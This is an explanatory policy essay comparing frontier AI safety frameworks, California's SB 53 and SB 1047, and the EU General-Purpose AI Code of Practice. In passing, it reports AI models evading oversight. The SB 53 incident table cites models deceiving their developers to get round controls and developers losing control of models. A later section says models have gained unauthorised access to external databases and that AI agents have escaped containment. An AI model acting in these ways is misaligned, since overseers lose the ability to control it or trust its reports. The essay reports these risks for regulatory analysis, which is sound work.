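# Duties to publish and follow a safety framework as the common model of frontier AI law

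## From company safety policies to legal duties

Frontier AI law governs companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it so far is built around the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. The European Union put a similar requirement into a code of practice under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

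These rules let developers decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. Compulsory outside audits, licences, strict liability for harm, or a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model would leave them less discretion. It is still unclear whether adopting the lighter rules early makes these alternatives harder or easier to enact.

### One entry in a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has an entry for biological and chemical weapons. The dangerous capability is the ability to speed up biological and chemical research and open it to more people, including would-be terrorists. A model reaches the threshold, which OpenAI labels "High", if it can give a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what that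 person could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must put strong security controls around any model that crosses the threshold, and must have safeguards against misuse working before it releases the model to outsiders.

A second tier, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

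Developers cannot directly test whether a model would enable a novice to make a weapon, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for legal compliance, describes evaluations that the company runs before release, having decided in advance which scores would be significant. Some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but none can prove that it has. OpenAI therefore adds further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw harmful help out of the model, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model partly through uplift trials, which compare how well novices do with and without the model.

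All of this happens inside the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not show otherwise. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

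Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and METR found that these have the same basic structure but differ in details that determine the outcome in particular cases. For example, Google DeepMind's biological threshold depends on how much extra harm one would expect at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates the same risk on four levels, according to the skill of the person the model helps. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions under which they would stop a release, and eight state conditions under which they would stop development.

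*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 per cent on the assessment's scale, three times the median score. Once a law obliges a company to comply with its own framework, vague commitments make that duty harder to enforce.

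### From Seoul to statute

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with a version dated 19 September 2023. The British government was then preparing the first international summit on AI safety, and it encouraged developers to publish their policies beforehand. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave transparency as the reason. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

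Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, turned this voluntary practice into a collective promise at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Only three of them had published detailed policies by then, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would name thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

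That last promise left the companies much discretion. They set their own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and could revise their approach if they publicly explained the change. No one could enforce any of the commitments. Some of those who welcomed them expected law to follow. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

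California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a lighter successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta trace this history in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They compared nine texts, including state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found the same four requirements in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. They think the texts grew alike because the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in one drafting process after another, not because one jurisdiction exported its model to the rest.

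A ban on deploying high-risk models was lost between Seoul and the state laws. An early version of the RAISE Act would have imposed one in New York, but legislators removed it, as CSIS notes. The core of SB 53 remains, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The state laws define a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty to comply gives the developer's own promises legal force. If its framework contains a promise to halt, the developer must keep it, but the quoted requirement does not impose a halting rule on a developer that left one out.

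It therefore matters which of OpenAI's two documents the law attaches to. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. When it appeared, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The biological thresholds are worded identically in both documents, but the legal document sets a far lower threshold for harm. It starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, in line with California's definition of catastrophic risk, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. However, the Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that each tier triggers, including the halt at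 "Critical". The legal document's tables of tiers don't list safeguards. A separate passage gives a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which a regulator would find harder to check than the Preparedness Framework's commitments.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

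### A duty to plan, and to keep to the plan

This kind of rule, called a publish-and-follow duty here, legally requires a developer to write a safety framework, disclose it and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to the developer. Such duties are new to AI but have a long history elsewhere. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Some rules prescribe the means, such as a particular filter or procedure. Others prescribe the result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, when the firm is planning, by requiring it to study its own hazards and write its own rules for controlling them.

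Their clearest example is food safety. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to review their processes stage by stage, identify the "critical control points" at which they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Each plant chooses its own limits and does not need its plan approved in advance, though inspectors may later find the plan inadequate. The structure is close to that of a frontier safety framework, with capability thresholds in place of critical control points.

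Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach most promising where the government can neither measure the harmful output well nor prescribe one technique that would suit every firm for long. Frontier AI seems to fit, because a regulator cannot measure catastrophes that have not happened, and a safeguard prescribed in 2024 might be useless for a 2026 model. But the same lack of knowledge makes it hard for the regulator to tell a good plan from a poor one.

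They also set out when a firm will keep to its plan. A firm that looks only at its accounts will do so if the plan's net cost (what the safety measures cost minus what they bring in) is less than the expected penalty for ignoring it (the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction). If holding back a model would cost $50 million and the expected penalty is $1 million, the penalty alone will not lead the firm to hold the model back.

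A less obvious problem is that a firm may avoid planning if it must act on what it finds. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its operations will reveal a saving of $1 million, so the study has an expected value of $100,000. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, which gives the firm a reason to skip the study. A developer under a publish-and-follow duty cannot skip the plan, because the law requires one, but it can promise less or promise it less precisely. The difference between OpenAI's two documents is consistent with that incentive but does not prove that the incentive played a part.

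### Four alternatives

In an outside audit, an independent body checks whether a developer follows its framework or has reduced its risks enough. Of the four alternatives, this is closest to the existing duty, since Coglianese and Lazer treat third-party auditing as one of the ordinary choices in designing management-based rules.

Licensing means that a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority permits it. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

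Strict liability makes a developer legally responsible for harm its model causes, even if the developer was not careless. Courts apply it after the harm has occurred, and a developer could face it with or without a safety framework.

A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. People can easily confuse it with a compute threshold because laws express both in computing operations, but a threshold only determines who has duties. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the US state laws and 10^25 for the heavier duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds both thresholds but may proceed if it meets the duties that apply to it. A cap of 10^26 would make the same training run illegal, regardless of the company's safety framework.

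### How one rule could shut out another

The most direct way to keep states from going beyond the publish-and-follow duty is to prohibit it by law. A federal law might establish the duty nationwide and forbid states to add to it. Whether a law does this depends on whether, under its text, a state would violate it by passing an audit or licensing law.

Legislators might also drop an alternative because the template already exists. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" of this kind, with the New York and Massachusetts bills moving quickly towards California's lighter version once the state had settled on it. This is harder to establish than a prohibition, because legislatures drop provisions for many reasons. SB 53 itself included a compulsory outside evaluation for part of the summer of 2025 but lost it before passage, when no state had yet enacted a template. Industry opposition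 would explain that loss. A case should count as shutting out only if the provision was under consideration before the template existed and there is some evidence that the template, and not just lobbying, led legislators to drop it.

The slowest way is for nobody to build the institution the alternative would need. A licensing authority needs staff who can judge a model, and an audit requirement needs auditors. A law that requires only published documents may produce neither. Even an established inspectorate can fall short. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office found that the Agriculture Department's inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate food-safety plans. An office with powers, a budget and people who can do the work would be evidence that the institution is being built.

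The template may also have no effect on an alternative, or legislators may add the alternative on top of it, as Illinois did with outside audits. In food safety, the Agriculture Department kept its planning rule and added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so plants had to follow their own plans and also meet a government standard. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers under its statute, for reasons unrelated to the planning rule.

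## California's SB 53

California's legislature passed a far more demanding bill, SB 1047, before it settled on a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill required a safety plan and outside audits, banned unreasonably dangerous models, and set penalties that rose with the cost of training. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the safety plan but dropped most of the other provisions.

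### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol, set up cybersecurity protections and make sure they could shut a model down completely before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside auditing. The older bill would also have created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

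That ban amounted to a duty of care. A developer could have followed its own protocol exactly and still broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 has no such test, so a developer can satisfy it by following a weak framework.

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* compares the two bills. It notes that SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million and then $60 million. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

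In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Industry pressure probably mattered too. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), a news report on a talk by Wiener, attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. Critics had attacked the shutdown requirement in particular as technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

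After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. SB 53 was then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would turn it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, drawing on the group's recommendations. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

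### What the statute requires

SB 53 counts operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as in the original training run, toward the 10^26 that make a model a frontier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived in AGORA). A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for later training is therefore a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model needs no framework, but it must still publish a short report at each release, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. However, the section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a company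 with $400 million in revenue that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section.

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
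- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
- its response to incidents, and the internal governance meant to ensure that staff carry all this out;
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The statute sets no minimum for any of these. The Assembly committee reads it as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could write that it uses no outside assessors and still have a valid framework.

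The company must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The statute doesn't define either word, but on the natural reading they impose different duties. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will review certain test results before every release. The company implements that promise by setting up the committee and the tests, and complies with it by holding the review every time, even when a competitor has just released something better.

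A large frontier developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the statute does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. The statute also does not require the developer to publish a change before acting on it. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser threshold the next day and publish the revision three weeks later.

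The report due at each release would make that harder to conceal. A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

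Internal use does not trigger a public report, but the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to comply because it also covers statements outside the documents the law requires. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, whether in a framework or in a press release. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

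Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large company. Even if detection were certain, a single violation would add at most $1 million to the expected penalty in Coglianese and Lazer's calculation. The total could be higher if the Attorney General could count many violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

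SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary liability law. But it bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it overrides any they adopted on or after 1 January 2025. Local authorities therefore cannot add to the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, though the state legislature can.

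### What the drafters took out

In July 2025, before the bill was loosened, the Assembly committee amended it to require yearly outside audits of whether developers complied with their own protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed their removal among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns" in its second analysis, dated 11 September. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General could no longer use regulations to update the definition of who is covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would make yearly recommendations to the legislature. Contractors lost their whistleblower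 protection.

The drafters also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what a developer must report to the state within 15 days.

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
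| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, under a revised definition of catastrophic risk |

The July draft would have required a report if someone, such as a foreign intelligence service, stole a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Under the statute, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident.

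The revised definition of catastrophic risk has a gap in its coverage of cyberattacks. The July draft counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the statute counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The cyberattack category therefore doesn't cover a model that helps human hackers bring down a power grid, although a developer may choose to address that danger in its framework.

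The final statute also dropped some disclosure requirements. The July draft would have required a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, how much time and access it gave outside assessors, and whether it restricted what they could reveal. The statute requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The draft would also have made assessments of internal use public, but under the statute developers send confidential summaries of them to the Office of Emergency Services.

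Some changes made the law stronger. The July draft required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and a later version added the words "comply with". The threshold for deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50, so the law covers more scenarios.

Lobbying is the most likely explanation for the cuts. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had been weakened after the tech industry lobbied against it, and the committee's account is consistent with this. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

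Compulsory audits remained under discussion after the amendment. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. Later that year, Newsom signed two laws setting standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### The case for starting with disclosure

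People who defend SB 53 argue that it is the right thing to do while so little is known, and they do not generally claim that it makes AI safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called for a "trust but verify" approach, meant to reduce serious risks without losing the benefits of innovation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public authorities then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to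 write better rules.

John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion from the centre-right in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A state that had written detailed testing requirements into law in 2024 might now be enforcing tests that every new model passes or that no longer measure anything important.

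Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, is at Anthropic, and one member of its advisory group is at OpenAI. These ties are relevant but don't refute the report's argument, which readers can test against the statute.

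SB 53 plainly provides the "trust" half of "trust but verify", but its provisions for verification are thinner. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue and can receive reports from whistleblowers. But SB 53 gives neither of them a specific power to inspect a developer, demand the full results behind a published summary or test a model, so they have to rely on whatever general investigative powers they already hold. The working group had recommended third-party assessments, and according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July audit requirement was meant to carry out that recommendation. The legislature removed the requirement, which was the part of the scheme that would have given independent auditors access to developers. The statute's findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier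 developers taking due care", which implies that transparency is not sufficient.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal law under which developers would still publish frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet federal standards. Government examiners would do most of the checking, with help from private verifiers that the government accredits and supervises. Developers would also file quarterly disclosures on how far they had automated their own AI research.

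Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets equally demanding conditions for any federal law. Private assessors might gradually take over the checking as a market for it develops, but the government must always keep the authority to act when they fail. The paper says a proposal that does not meet the minimum conditions "must not preempt any state law regulating frontier AI". SB 53 would fall well short of these conditions as a federal standard, because it sets no required level of safety, provides no examiners and gives no authority the power to step in before harm occurs. Wiener, however, said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though he also thought it was too soon to judge how well the law worked.

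### What legislators would learn

The disagreement is partly about whether disclosure can produce the evidence needed for the next law. SB 53 should produce a good record of what companies promise. Anyone can compare successive versions of a framework, read the stated reason for a change and see whether a release report mentions the steps that the framework requires. Before 2026, no law required a company to keep such a record complete.

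A legislator considering compulsory audits would want to know how often developers break their own frameworks, but this is harder to learn because the main source is the developers themselves. The ban on false statements gives them a reason to be honest. Whistleblowers can correct what developers report, but SB 53's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

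The accuracy of the risk assessments is even harder to judge. The statute's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative sections require reporting without standardising it. One company might test whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory, while another tests its model with written questions. If both report a low biological risk, a reader cannot tell which model is safer, or whether either company is right.

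Reports of near misses would be especially useful, because they reveal weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Suppose developers lose control of a model 40 times in a year and one of those events injures somebody. Unless another category applies, they have to report only that one. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which in this example could include only one of the 40 failures. Because the summary will be anonymised, legislators may also not learn whether the failures came from one company or several.

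The legislature may not receive evidence about internal use. The statute allows the state to send it incident and whistleblower reports, but that provision does not mention the confidential summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know can access. This is a serious omission if companies use their most capable models internally for months before release.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, which might injure no one and so might not have to be reported. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argued that voluntary company reports had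 "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and greater visibility into internal deployments. SB 53 requires narrow incident reporting and provides some visibility into internal deployments on a confidential basis, but it creates no dedicated power to investigate.

The case for starting with disclosure can still hold despite these gaps, as long as legislators are free to close them. SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", according to Carnegie's analysis. A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from adding to it would weaken this argument, because California could keep collecting evidence but could no longer act on it.

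## The European Union's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to control the risks of their most powerful models. It does not mention safety frameworks, which California's statute requires companies to write. The EU leaves frameworks to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under Article 55.

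### The binding duties

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Systemic risk is the risk, specific to the most capable models, of widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 but not SB 53.

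*Article 55*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

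A developer could follow its framework fully, as SB 53 requires, and still violate Article 55's duty to mitigate if the framework left a serious risk in place. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, so a company would struggle to know from the text alone when it had done enough.

Independent experts drafted the Code. The relevant chapter, *Safety and Security*, has ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission decided on 1 August 2025 that the Code "adequately covers" the legal obligations, as the civil society project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

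### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory must first write a safety framework. Its management must approve the framework within four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and list who in the company is responsible for what.

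The framework must be "state-of-the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. As written, this is demanding, because copying the industry's best work might not be enough. Even a company that combined every leading practice of its peers would have scored only about half the available marks in the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks.

For each model, the signatory then works through a fixed sequence. It has to consider four risks in every case:

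- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes accidents and threats to democratic processes. The cyber category covers models that make human hackers more effective, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

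Next, the company analyzes each risk by writing scenarios of how the harm might come about, testing the model, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and they need enough time, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks and methods.

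The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

Suppose a developer's second cyber tier begins when a model can break into an ordinary company's network without help. A new model falls just short in testing, but the developer plans to give it better tools after release. A developer applying a reasonable margin would treat the model as if it had already reached the second tier and put that tier's safeguards in place first.

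If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment. The same applies if the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The sixteen companies at Seoul had made a similar promise in 2024, but SB 53 has no such rule.

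This is the most important substantive difference between the two texts, though it is smaller than it looks because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code gives no maximum probability or number of deaths. A company with a high tolerance for risk would rarely have to stop, but it must justify its criteria to a supervisor, who may reject the argument.

The Code gives companies less discretion over cybersecurity. A signatory's protections must at least withstand untrustworthy insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code lists measures such as encrypting the model's weights in storage and keeping a register of every device that stores them. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same aims. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this part of the Code prescribes the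 means as well as requiring a plan. The cybersecurity commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

### The model report

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. In the central part of the report, the signatory argues in detail that the remaining risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. California's legislature dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

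The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A supervisor can use the samples to check whether the model really failed at a task or the test was badly built. Other parts describe the safeguards and their limitations, the findings of any outside evaluators, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

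The company must give the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report with the reasons for release. The company does not have to wait for the Office's approval.

A signatory must revise the report if a near miss, a new way of testing models or anything else undermines the report's argument. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a revision, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

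These reports would give the Commission much of the evidence that SB 53 will not give California's legislature. The Code's rules on incidents also go further than SB 53's. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. Near misses do not need separate reports, but an incident report should include any pattern of near misses connected to the incident.

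Each signatory must also review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and the review must record every time the company departed from the framework and why. Samwald and colleagues do not list this review among the documents sent automatically to the AI Office, but the Commission can ask for it. A complete set of these reviews would be the best available evidence of how often developers depart from their own frameworks.

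California requires more than the Code does on the internal use of unreleased models. Large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from such use. Signatories of the Code must monitor a model's risks throughout development, but they need not submit a model report until they put the model on the market.

### What the supervisor sees and what the public sees

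Under Measure 1.4, signatories must give the AI Office their whole framework without redactions. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only if and insofar as "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and a summary is enough. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

| Document | AI Office, under the Code | Public, under the Code | Public, under SB 53 |
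|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of the company's internal approval | Summary, if necessary; no deadline | The framework itself, with limited redactions |
| Changes to the framework | Full text within five business days of approval | Summary, if necessary; no deadline | New version and reasons within 30 days of a material change |
| Report on a new model | Full report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report | Summary, if necessary; no deadline | Report at release, including a summary of risk assessments from large developers |

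The Code does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the initial decision. The AI Office could object, since the Code is to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. However, a company need not publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

The EU code mainly requires developers to disclose their frameworks to a supervisor. CSIS counted publication among the requirements that the code shares with the American bills, but the code requires developers to publish only an abridged version, and only under certain conditions. The three regimes agree that a developer should write a framework and show it to somebody outside the company, but not that the public should be able to read it.

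A supervisor can see information that would be unwise to publish, such as the weak points in a company's defences or samples of a model's answers about pathogens. It can also compare rival companies' unredacted reports. But outsiders have little way of telling whether the supervisor reads those reports carefully, whereas anyone can check public documents. The researchers who found vague commitments in twelve companies' frameworks needed no powers of investigation, because the companies had put the frameworks online.

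Companies covered by both the EU and Californian regimes give the AI Office and the public different versions of their frameworks. The Code requires a full framework to describe the safeguards for each tier, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain details missing from the tables in its published Frontier Governance Framework. California does not require a company with a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to publish its framework, so how much the public learns may depend on Measure 10.2.

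### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The Commission's powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

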